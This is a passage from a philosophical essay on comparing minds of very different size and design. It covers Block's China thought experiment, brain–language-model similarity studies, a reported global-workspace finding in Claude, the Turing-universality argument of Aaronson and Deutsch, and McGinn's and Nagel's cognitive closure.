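Adding machines that use different methods can make different errors. A machine that adds in columns and forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 plus 59, but it can't make that mistake with 31 plus 42, because there is nothing to carry. A machine that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could get 85 or 105 for the first sum if its estimate is bad, and it could also get the second sum wrong. A machine that looks up every total in a table could have any wrong number in any entry.

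The machines also learn differently. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and learning one doesn't help with the next. The column adder needs only the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying to add numbers of any length. Damage also affects the machines differently. Losing one entry makes the table get one sum wrong, but losing 6 plus 9 makes the column adder fail on the 199 of those 10,000 sums in which a 6 stands above a 9.

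If a set of gears and a group of neurons both fail to carry, learn from 100 examples and lose the same 199 sums, they share a design in a useful sense. These tests don't depend on the size or speed of the systems, so we can also use them to compare a human mind with one that runs a million times faster.

But a match on one test is weak evidence of a shared design, because shared experience can also produce it. Two students who learn from the same faulty textbook will make the same errors, even if their brains are very different. Language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up human errors without having a human-like design. The effects of damage are a better test in this respect, since people don't acquire the symptoms of a stroke by learning them. A match is also more convincing if researchers specified the level of description and the expected result beforehand. Otherwise,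 they can keep changing the description until it fits.

### The nation of China

The philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) tests whether a design can survive an enormous change of size and speed. Block was attacking functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how its internal states relate to its inputs, its outputs and one another, whatever it is made of. He imagined that the government of China gave each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and connected them all to an artificial body for an hour. Each citizen follows a simple rule, such as sending a certain signal when a certain input arrives and satellites overhead display a certain symbol. Together, the rules describe how some person's mind works. Functionalism seems to imply that the nation would have a mind like that person's, but Block doubted that it would feel anything.

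In Block's version, the citizens carry out a machine table, a list that gives the output and the next state for every combination of input and current state. People who retell the story often have each citizen play a neuron instead, which changes whether the nation has the same architecture as a brain.

The machine table could match the person's behaviour exactly, but no group of citizens would correspond to the person's visual system or memory. If the radios failed in one province, the nation would stop responding properly in a scattered set of situations, whereas a stroke can take away a person's speech and leave his sight intact. So the nation would do the same task as the brain but fail the test of damage. It would also be far too small, because a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, each either firing or silent, has 2 to the power of 10¹¹ possible states, and a billion citizens could cover almost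 none of the table.

If the citizens play neurons, then by Bostrom's figures each citizen must play 100 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses. If a citizen needs one second to handle each synapse, a step that takes the brain 5 milliseconds will take the nation 500,000 seconds, or almost six days. One second of the person's thought would take more than three years, and Block's hour would take about 11,400 years. Radio signals cross China in a few hundredths of a second, so signal delays would not prevent the nation from working as a unit at this pace.

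This second nation does have the brain's architecture at the level of neurons and their connections, although it runs a hundred million times slower. It would make the same errors in the same order, and if its citizens adjusted the strengths of the synapses as a brain does, it would learn from experience in the same way. If the citizens who played the neurons in the language areas dropped out, it would lose speech but not sight.

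Someone could still object that this level of description omits hormones and other chemicals, which spread through a brain without following its wiring. The nation would need extra rules to imitate them. Its artificial body would also be useless in ordinary surroundings, because a thrown ball would hit it long before it completed a step. Block himself doubts that the nation would be conscious. If it has the brain's architecture and feels nothing, consciousness depends on more than architecture at this level, but the nation and the brain still share a design.

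### Sloman's space of minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a way to record such mixed results. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he rejected both a sharp line between things that have minds and things that don't, and a smooth scale from simple minds to complex ones. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and which mechanisms make those abilities possible. He expected many discontinuities, because a mechanism is often either present or absent.

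On such a chart, the two nations of China would have the same abilities but different mechanisms. Vinge's sped-up dog would differ from an ordinary dog only in speed. A language model that adds 36 and 59 correctly would share one ability with a schoolchild but not the mechanism behind it. A single scale of intelligence could not show these differences.

One weakness of the chart is that someone has to choose which abilities and mechanisms to list. A person who cares about conversation will draw it differently from one who cares about navigation, and a much larger mind might have abilities that nobody thought to include. The chart also doesn't measure how different two minds are. Researchers have since tried to measure this by comparing what happens inside them.

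### What similarity scores measure

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Architecture of Language*, compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to language. They gave each model the same material, recorded the activity of its units, and fitted a formula that predicted each brain response as a weighted sum of those activities. They then tested the formula on material they had held back. In two of their three data sets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the measurement noise. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better. Even untrained models, with random connection strengths, did surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture itself contributed to the match.

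Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same kind of data and found simpler explanations. Earlier researchers had often split the recordings at random, so many test moments came just before or after moments used to fit the formula. Because the recorded signals change slowly, a formula based only on which moments were close together did better on such splits than the language models. With a stricter split of one large data set, each sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for everything the untrained models had predicted. For a trained model, these features and simple word meanings accounted for most of the match.

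Other studies compare artificial networks with one another. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claimed that as networks become larger and more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. For each of about a thousand captioned pictures, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

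Later tests support part of the claim. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, and their best translations came close to the second model's own representations of the same text. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise just because networks get larger. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Uncorrected scores are therefore a particularly poor way to compare minds that differ greatly in size.

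Even a perfect score would not establish a shared architecture. A mercury thermometer and a digital one work quite differently but give almost the same readings because both respond to temperature. Similarly, a brain and a language model that process the same sentence may both respond to its length, its topic and the meanings of its words. Huh and colleagues compared networks with different architectures, so if their claim is right, representations can converge even when designs differ. Most of these scores are also correlations. To find out what a system uses a representation for, researchers have to change the representation and observe the effect.

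### A workspace in a language model

In the most detailed recent comparison between a language model's organisation and the brain's, researchers at Anthropic looked for a counterpart of the global workspace, a design from neuroscience that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel without our awareness, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the version they helped to develop, in which neurons with long fibres amplify the selected information and send it across the brain. These neurons are most densely packed in the prefrontal cortex and other high-level areas.

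In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) began by looking for what a model could put into words. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured how a tiny change in the activity at each layer would affect the model's present and future output. They calculated the average J_ℓ = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ] over many positions in 1,000 sample texts, where h_ℓ is the list of numbers that represents the activity at layer ℓ. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce it at some point. They call the set of combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space.

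When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

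Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the model was reading a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing in fluent Spanish. They repeated this with eight passages and got much the same results.

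Gurnee and colleagues damaged the model by removing the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position across a range of layers. It could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest damage, its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also did worse at translation, summaries and sonnets than an undamaged Haiku 4.5. It did much better on arithmetic problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

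One of their results shows why overall similarity scores can mislead. When they divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, the inside part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. Two systems could therefore agree on more than 90 per cent of the variation in their activity and still differ in the small part that controls what they report.

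The J-space also resembles the brain's workspace in some details. When a person is shown something barely visible, the brain tends to respond either strongly across many areas or hardly at all, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names. Activity in the early layers varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it switched sharply to one country or the other.

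How the capacities compare depends on whether we count patterns or distinct ideas. About 25 J-space patterns are active at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the patterns are near-synonyms or share a topic, and Dehaene and Naccache report that they amount to about six distinct ideas across the whole network, with one or two in any layer.

The J-space is physically arranged quite differently from the brain's workspace. It has no units of its own and shares those that carry everything else. Within one step, information passes through the model's layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace relies on loops that keep information active. Izak Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, denies that the model has a workspace, since nothing in the J-space returns to the layers that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache reply in effect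 that successive layers can serve as successive moments, and that each word the model produces becomes input for the next step. But they accept that the model has no activity of its own between tasks, so it can't reproduce the patterns of resting brain activity that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt.

Critics also disagree about how much of the theory the evidence supports. Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Among them, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and some evidence that these form a single stream in which earlier contents shape later ones. They find less evidence for a full workspace, which would connect specialised modules and send the same information to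 all of them. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the model shares some of the brain's architectural features, and say they have not shown that it has such modules.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more hostile. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. He also objects, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report. This is a fair complaint about the name, but the claim about how the model is organised could have been proved false. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" might have changed the language the model wrote in, or might have left its choice of author unchanged.

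The theory also led to at least one new test. Dehaene and Naccache say that people and other animals can learn to connect two events separated by a second or two only if they are conscious of the first, and they suggested looking for something similar in the model. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, devised sequences in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when other words separated the first and last, but not when the two were adjacent.

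Shared errors are less convincing evidence of a shared design. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to ignore a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. People who try not to think of a white bear have the same difficulty. But merely mentioning the concept had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the model may have been responding only to the word.

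Even if the resemblance is real, it may come from the task. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are publicly available. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory, but took no strong view on whether it is like the brain's workspace. He had expected something like this, because a network that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to keep the 7 somewhere, and it is efficient to keep it in a form that many later processes can use.

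Dehaene and Naccache likewise suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible reasoning, and that brains and networks reached it separately. So far the evidence comes from brains and a few language models, which have broadly similar designs and all learned from human writing. If the suggestion is right, a far larger mind that reasoned in steps would probably need a workspace too, but its workspace might hold many more ideas at once than ours does.

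## The argument that all general minds differ only in quantity

A mind with a workspace for a thousand ideas might seem able to have thoughts that no human could. People who accept the universality argument deny this, because they think that we are already universal. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A mind works by physical processes, and a Turing machine could compute any physical process.
2. A person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
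3. A person could therefore carry out any computation that a larger mind performs, so nothing such a mind does is beyond a person in principle.
4. The two minds therefore differ only in speed and memory.

The argument does not depend on architecture, because it concerns only which computations each mind could eventually complete. It would apply to a planet-sized machine and a person with a pencil even if their designs had nothing in common at any useful level of description.

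The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that he modelled his machine on a person. In 1936 a "computer" was someone who calculated with pencil and paper, and Turing gave his machine a finite number of symbols because he thought a person could not handle infinitely many without confusion. He then showed that one such machine could imitate all the others. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) quotes his 1950 conclusion that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of computation.

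### Bostrom, Aaronson and Deutsch

Bostrom used the first steps of this argument in his post about the genius poodles, but he drew a different conclusion. He argued that a person with enough scrap paper and speed could be a superintelligence, "provided she run an appropriate program", because whatever a finite superintelligence does is Turing computable. He guessed that the program would fit in a person's long-term memory. It might consist of a few facts about the layout of a neural network and a fairly simple learning rule. If it was too long to memorise, someone could write it on the scrap paper.

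In a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines were possible, but had "real trouble" with the idea that we would understand them no better than dogs understand us. He compared this idea to the mistake of expecting other machines to be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. If it has 1,000 states, it can't check whether the brackets in a formula match once 1,000 or more are open at the same time, because it can't keep count. A Turing machine can keep the count on its tape, however high it goes. There is no further jump of this kind, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower.

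Aaronson later made the more precise conjecture that for every AI that could physically exist, there is a number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He called this a strong guess, based mainly on the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a person following fixed rules can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

He thinks that minds could be more intelligent than ours. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), he said that mundane constraints, such as the brain's energy supply and the width of the birth canal, have limited human intelligence. He conjectures only that no mind differs from ours in the way that a Turing machine differs from a finite automaton.

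Deutsch makes the stronger claim, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch replied that our hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and that we can raise both to the level of any other entity. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

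Deutsch was partly answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argued in his book that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something else, then in his view Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural. But if Rees is right, the world may still be explicable to some other mind, just as quantum theory is a natural explanation even though chimpanzees can't follow it.

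A writer in one online discussion applied the argument to the comparison with ants, saying that an ordinary person is closer to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee, because somewhere between bees and people brains became able to learn anything that can be learned. Chimpanzees could never launch a rocket, but the writer could think of nothing similarly useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could. This compares a superintelligence with everyone who will ever live, which favours humans much more than comparing it with one person.

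### Computable minds

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) describes the Church–Turing thesis as a claim about which functions of whole numbers an idealised person with unlimited resources could compute. The thesis alone does not establish that minds are computable. A claim about brains or planet-sized machines needs the stronger principle, which Deutsch has defended, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process.

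Bostrom set aside three possible exceptions. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought is not computable. Some philosophers have discussed supertasks, in which a machine completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. The universe might also contain too little matter for some computations. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that theorists have described hypercomputers, imaginary machines that could compute things no Turing machine can.

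The universality argument would fail for a mind that relied on an uncomputable process. Nobody has found such a process in nature, and there is a fairly good reason to think brains don't use one. Rule and Piantadosi note that a brain can be in only a finite, though enormous, number of states, so a Turing machine could in theory simulate it. The same reasoning applies to any larger mind with a finite number of states.

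The argument also covers quantum computers. In the Scientific American interview *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, Aaronson recalled learning as a boy that BASIC could express anything that any other programming language could. He later came to see quantum mechanics as a more powerful programming language, but only in what it lets a machine compute in a reasonable time.

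### How slow is slow motion?

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson imagined a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than we do. If the minds of the future were like that, he wrote, we could still understand history by playing it in "extreme slow motion". Following one day of the fast human's thought would take us 27 years. If the human were a million times faster, following one second would take more than eleven days, and a day would take over 2,700 years. At a billion times faster, one second would take almost 32 years.

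Aaronson allowed that *k* might be around 10²⁰. A person would then need about 3.2 trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thought, or about 230 times the age of the universe.

Faster parts alone could not account for a factor of 10²⁰, since even the switches in Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus are only 5 billion times faster than a neuron. A machine with switches that fast would also have to do as much in each step as a person does in 20 billion steps. A very large machine could do this because its parts all work at once, while a person with a pencil has to work through them one at a time. "Slowing down" in Aaronson's conjecture therefore has to make up for differences in size as well as speed.

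Understanding a mind may require a far smaller slowdown than simulating it. By Bostrom's larger estimate, a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, so someone working through them by hand at one per second would need 3.2 billion years to reproduce a single second of a friend's thought. Yet friends understand each other fairly well at normal speed, because they share concepts and can leave out almost everything that happens in their brains. A larger mind might also be able to summarise its reasoning for us, as a mathematician can convey the main idea of a long proof in a few sentences.

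But the comparison with friends doesn't guarantee that we could understand a larger mind's summary, because we may not share the concepts it would need. Failing to understand an AI at a particular speed wouldn't refute Aaronson's conjecture either, because a supporter could always reply that the AI was still running too fast.

### Carrying out and understanding

Even someone who had time to carry out every step of a computation might not understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up what to do with the characters and passes out sensible replies, without understanding a word. Many philosophers answer that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle disagreed, but even his critics don't credit the man with understanding,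 so the example is a problem for the universality argument whether or not the system understands.

The same thing can happen without any dispute about language. Suppose a woman carries out a strong chess program by hand, with the pieces and squares coded as numbers. She could produce winning moves without ever learning that the numbers describe a game. We can also understand computations we have never carried out. Anyone who knows that an odd number times an odd number is odd can see that 3 to the power of 1,000 is odd, without working out its 478 digits.

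The step from "a person could carry out any computation" to "nothing is beyond a person" therefore needs another premise, that whoever can carry out a computation can understand it. In an online discussion of Aaronson's conjecture, one critic argued that a well-trained, immortal, sped-up dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does calculus. If being able to simulate the program were enough, the dog could understand integral calculus. The critic didn't assume that Aaronson meant anything so strong, but suggested that the argument might prove too much.

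Bostrom's poodles could do what the critic describes, but instructions a dog cannot understand would give it no more insight than extra time gave Vinge's dog.

A defender can reply that nobody could teach a dog what a program is, whereas people invented universal computers and write programs for them. Rule and Piantadosi similarly hold that human minds can construct, carry out and even analyse virtually any computation, not just follow rules mechanically. As evidence, they point out that people learn universal systems and can reason about how they behave. One such system is Rule 110, a row of black and white squares in which eight rules determine each square's next colour from its current colour and its two neighbours' colours. If set up correctly, the row can carry out any computation.

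This does separate us from dogs. But a person who understands the eight rules may have no idea what a particular row of a trillion squares is computing. People's success with small programs doesn't show that they could analyse programs of any length. A person who only carried out a program written by a larger mind would be in much the same position as the poodles, who depend on someone else to write the tape.

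Deutsch avoids part of this problem because he doesn't equate computing with explaining. In his view, an ape mainly lacks the right program. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. He doubted that the ape's smaller memory would matter much, since a person in conversation uses only a small part of what he knows. He added that the project would be highly immoral, because it would create a person in deficient hardware.

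This suggests that another program might be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond the ape's. Deutsch disagrees, because he thinks a universal explainer can already explain anything explicable. He described his belief that all interesting problems are soluble as a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. He defended it by saying that anyone who claims something is impossible has to explain why. That is a reasonable demand, but we could still have a limit that nobody has explained. Turing defined computation precisely enough to prove that universal machines exist. Nobody has defined explanation as precisely, so nobody has given a similar proof that universal explainers exist, or that we are among them.

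Patel said that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, which means they can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that the obstacle is software, except in people with brain damage. He compared the low scorers with a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through learning it. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch replied that researchers could have missed some other cause, such as a trait that affects how adults treat a child without the adults noticing.

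He may be right that the twin studies don't settle the matter. But if brains do limit what different people can learn, it's hard to treat universality as something a mind either has or lacks. A sceptic in another online debate asked at roughly what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If there is no such threshold, and some people are closer to universal than others, a larger mind might be closer than even the cleverest human.

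### Finite memory

No brain or computer has the infinite tape of a Turing machine, so a person and a much larger mind are both, strictly speaking, finite automata. An automaton with more states can do things that a smaller one can't. Aaronson's comparison therefore works only if people can add memory whenever they need it.

A person with pencil and paper could simulate a mind by hand, up to a point. If a sheet holds 2,000 characters and is a tenth of a millimetre thick, the 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes in Bostrom's estimate of a brain's memory would fill a stack 25,000 kilometres high. A mind with a million times as much memory would need a stack of 25 billion kilometres, more than five times the distance to Neptune, and the person simulating it would spend most of their time travelling to the right page.

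Deutsch would add the memory to the brain itself, and he gives the same answer even for specialised hardware. Suppose some part of the brain enables us to love, and someone is born without it. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. Deutsch told Patel that the person could feel love with the device. If an alien had special hardware for concepts we lack, we could in principle equip ourselves with that too.

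Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Even if it were easy, the enlarged person would belong to a different comparison class from the original person. One participant in an online debate accepted that he might come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain, but he didn't think this future self could explain it to him as he is now. In kindergarten he could do basic arithmetic, and he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing it. By Deutsch's standard, an ape has no permanent disadvantage either, because someone could give it a human mind, yet we would still say that an ape can't understand quantum theory.

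Rule and Piantadosi address this difficulty by distinguishing what a mind's basic operations allow from what it can reach with its actual resources. They were responding to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that people never learn genuinely new concepts. Fodor reasoned that a person must test hypotheses about a concept to learn it, and must already be able to express the concept to state those hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi agree that a universal mind with unlimited time and memory would have no expressive power left to gain, but people have little time and memory, so they can still gain expressive power.

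People extend the range of concepts they can express partly by chunking, or treating a group of items as one. Rule and Piantadosi describe a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't directly express a concept that requires six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the concept by combining the names. A person who learns chunks that build on earlier chunks can keep extending this range without changing their basic operations.

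Chunking can take a very long time. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* compares people, who can hold seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that holds a trillion, and argues that such a machine would seem to us to have infinite memory. A person who formed groups of seven items, then groups of seven groups, and so on, would need only fifteen levels to cover a trillion items. But if no group ever repeated, the person would have to form about 170 billion groups, which would take more than 5,000 years at one per second without sleep.

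If the same groups kept recurring, as words do in a book, he would need far fewer. So our chances of grasping a very large mind's ideas depend on how regular the ideas are as well as how large. We might still be unable to grasp a thought made of a trillion unrelated details, even if each detail was simple.

### Problems that outgrow speed

Deutsch himself qualified the claim that we can run any program. He said that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe. The time needed can grow much faster than the number of cities.

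The simplest method is to measure every possible trip. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, so a computer that measured a billion per second would need nearly two years. With 30 cities, it would need about 140 trillion years. A computer a million times faster could handle only 24 cities in two years.

A better method makes a much greater difference. In 1962, researchers described a way to find the best routes through small groups of cities and reuse the results for larger groups. For *n* cities, this takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. The original computer, at a billion steps per second, could solve the 30-city problem in about sixteen minutes if it had enough memory. Two minds with equal speed and memory can therefore differ enormously in what they achieve if one knows a better method.

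This is a problem for the claim that minds differ "only in speed and memory". Someone who copied the better method step by step might be slower than the computer by a roughly fixed factor, but someone who had only his own inferior method would fall further behind with every city added. A supporter can reply that people can learn better methods, as they have learned this one. That is true of methods short enough to learn, but it doesn't tell us how long people would take to discover them.

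If the larger mind were a quantum computer, the time we would need to copy its steps might not be a fixed multiple of the time it takes. Aaronson told Scientific American about a quantum algorithm that finds one item among *N* in about √*N* steps, so it could search 10²⁰ items in roughly 10 billion steps. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer, but with the best general methods known, the time this takes grows exponentially with the quantum computer's size.

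Computer scientists have also proved that machines with more time or memory can solve some problems that machines with less cannot. Rule and Piantadosi cite these results, the hierarchy theorems, when they discuss the limits on actual people. Turing's theory therefore supports both sides, because all universal machines can do the same things if their resources are unlimited, but a larger machine can do more when resources are fixed.

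*Human ≠ AGI* takes the practical view. It argues that computers can run any algorithm a human uses, but humans can't emulate some algorithms that computers run. It concludes that humans are much further from a fully general machine than such a machine is from superintelligence. The writer who compared people with honeybees instead put the largest gap below humans. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns what people can do with the resources they have, and the second concerns what they could do eventually.

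Large minds face the same hard problems as we do, and the growing amount of computation these problems require limits them too. But a superintelligence could gain more from its extra resources than some people infer from this limit, because it wouldn't always need the perfect answer. A delivery company can profit from a route that is slightly shorter than its competitor's, even if neither has found the shortest.

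### What the argument rules out

If every possible mind is computable, no mind can solve uncomputable problems. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A larger mind could settle this for many programs that we can't, but no increase in size or speed would let it settle all of them. Deutsch told Patel that such limits need not stop us from understanding the world. If the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, we could still write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties, although we couldn't make some predictions.

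The argument also rules out a computable mind whose reasoning depends on an elementary step that no person could carry out. However strange its conclusions, we could break the process that led to them into operations simple enough to do with a pencil. If we can't understand a larger mind's thoughts, the reason must be the number of steps, how they fit together, or what they mean.

This leaves room for very large differences in practice. In one of the online debates about ants, someone compared a mind that makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time with one that makes them 0.000001 per cent of the time. If these are the error rates for each step of a plan and the mistakes are independent, the first mind would complete a hundred-step plan without error about once in 170 attempts, while the second would complete a million-step plan without error 99 times in 100. The first could do better by checking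 its work repeatedly, but that would take time and memory, which are assumed to be unlimited in the universality argument.

The argument also does not settle whether humans are subject to cognitive closure, meaning that they cannot form the concepts some subjects require. A person might be able to carry out every step of a larger mind's reasoning and still be unable to form the concepts needed to understand it.

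## Whether a much larger mind is beyond our judgement

Someone who accepts that a person could carry out every step of a larger mind's reasoning may still think that people are in no position to judge such a mind. Critics who call these comparisons presumptuous can put their case as an argument:

1. To judge a mind's design, one has to be able to model it, which means working out how its parts produce what it does.
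2. A much smaller mind cannot model a much larger one.
3. When a smaller mind compares itself with a much larger one, it is therefore guessing, and it can only guess in its own terms.

Much of the support for this argument comes from philosophers who were writing about consciousness and had no interest in planet-sized computers.

### Concepts we cannot form

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as electrons. McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. Our brains evolved, as our bodies did, and nothing guarantees that they can solve every problem we can recognise. A property that we can't grasp is no less real,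 just as infrared light is real even though we can't see it.

McGinn's own example was consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he thought we would never grasp that property. When we look inward, we find our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argued that people can only form concepts of the kinds of experience they have. Someone born blind has no concept of what it is like to see red, and none of us has a concept of what echolocation is like for a bat. Yet a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would seem to require that concept.

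He admitted that a long history of failure does not prove closure. One of his own examples shows the danger of claiming closure too soon. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that people would never understand what makes matter solid, and physics seems to have proved Locke wrong.

In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor summed up McGinn's position as being that we are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". Fodor thought the two might amount to the same thing, but they have different implications for large minds. If we are smart in the wrong way, a mind a million times larger with the same basic plan could still be unable to understand what we can't, while a small mind with a different plan might understand it. Bats, for example, have much smaller brains than ours but have an experience of echolocation that we lack.

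In *What is it like to be a bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) argued that there may be facts that humans could never state or understand, even if the species lasted for ever, because our minds can't work with the concepts those facts require. He described Martians who study us but can't imagine human experience. If they concluded that there is nothing definite that it is like to be human, we would know they were wrong. We would make the same mistake if we denied that a bat's experience is as rich as ours just because we can't describe it.

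This supports the presumption argument less than it seems to, because that argument is about a mind's design, and Nagel thought only the experience was out of reach. He saw no similar obstacle to human scientists learning how a bat's brain works, and he thought Martians might learn more about our brains than we ever will. A Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical event. Similarly, we might find out how a planet-sized computer stores its memories without ever knowing what it is like to be one, if it is like anything.

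To support the argument, then, there would have to be theories, as well as experiences, that we can't grasp. A review in The New York Review of Books of Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) suggests that we may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog can't understand calculus. In the book, Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine, and beings as far above us as we are above those people. In *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), the philosopher Terence Rajivan Edward objected that this comparison explains why the idea of truths beyond us is so natural but does not answer philosophers who think they have good reasons to reject it.

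Edward offered a different example. A child who knows the rules of chess is watching a game when one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child can't follow, and tests show that it will never be able to follow anything so complicated. Yet it has every concept it needs, including those of a king, a move and checkmate.

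If the losing side has three possible replies at each turn, a forced mate in four has only 27 lines of play. The child might follow each line and still fail to see how they fit together. A larger mind's design could be beyond us in the same way, even if we could describe every part of it in familiar words. Such a limit is compatible with the universality argument, because the child could go through all 27 lines with a pencil.

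Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, replied to McGinn that we can have a true theory without finding it intuitive. They pointed out that his evidence is mostly about bafflement, the sense that nothing we could say about neurons would make experience seem less mysterious. We might discover the correct theory of consciousness and remain just as baffled. Physicists have been in roughly this position with quantum theory for a century. They calculate with it very accurately but still disagree about what it means. Similarly, people could have a correct account of a larger mind, perhaps as equations or a computer model, that nobody finds intuitive.

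### Ants, pigeonholes and Golem

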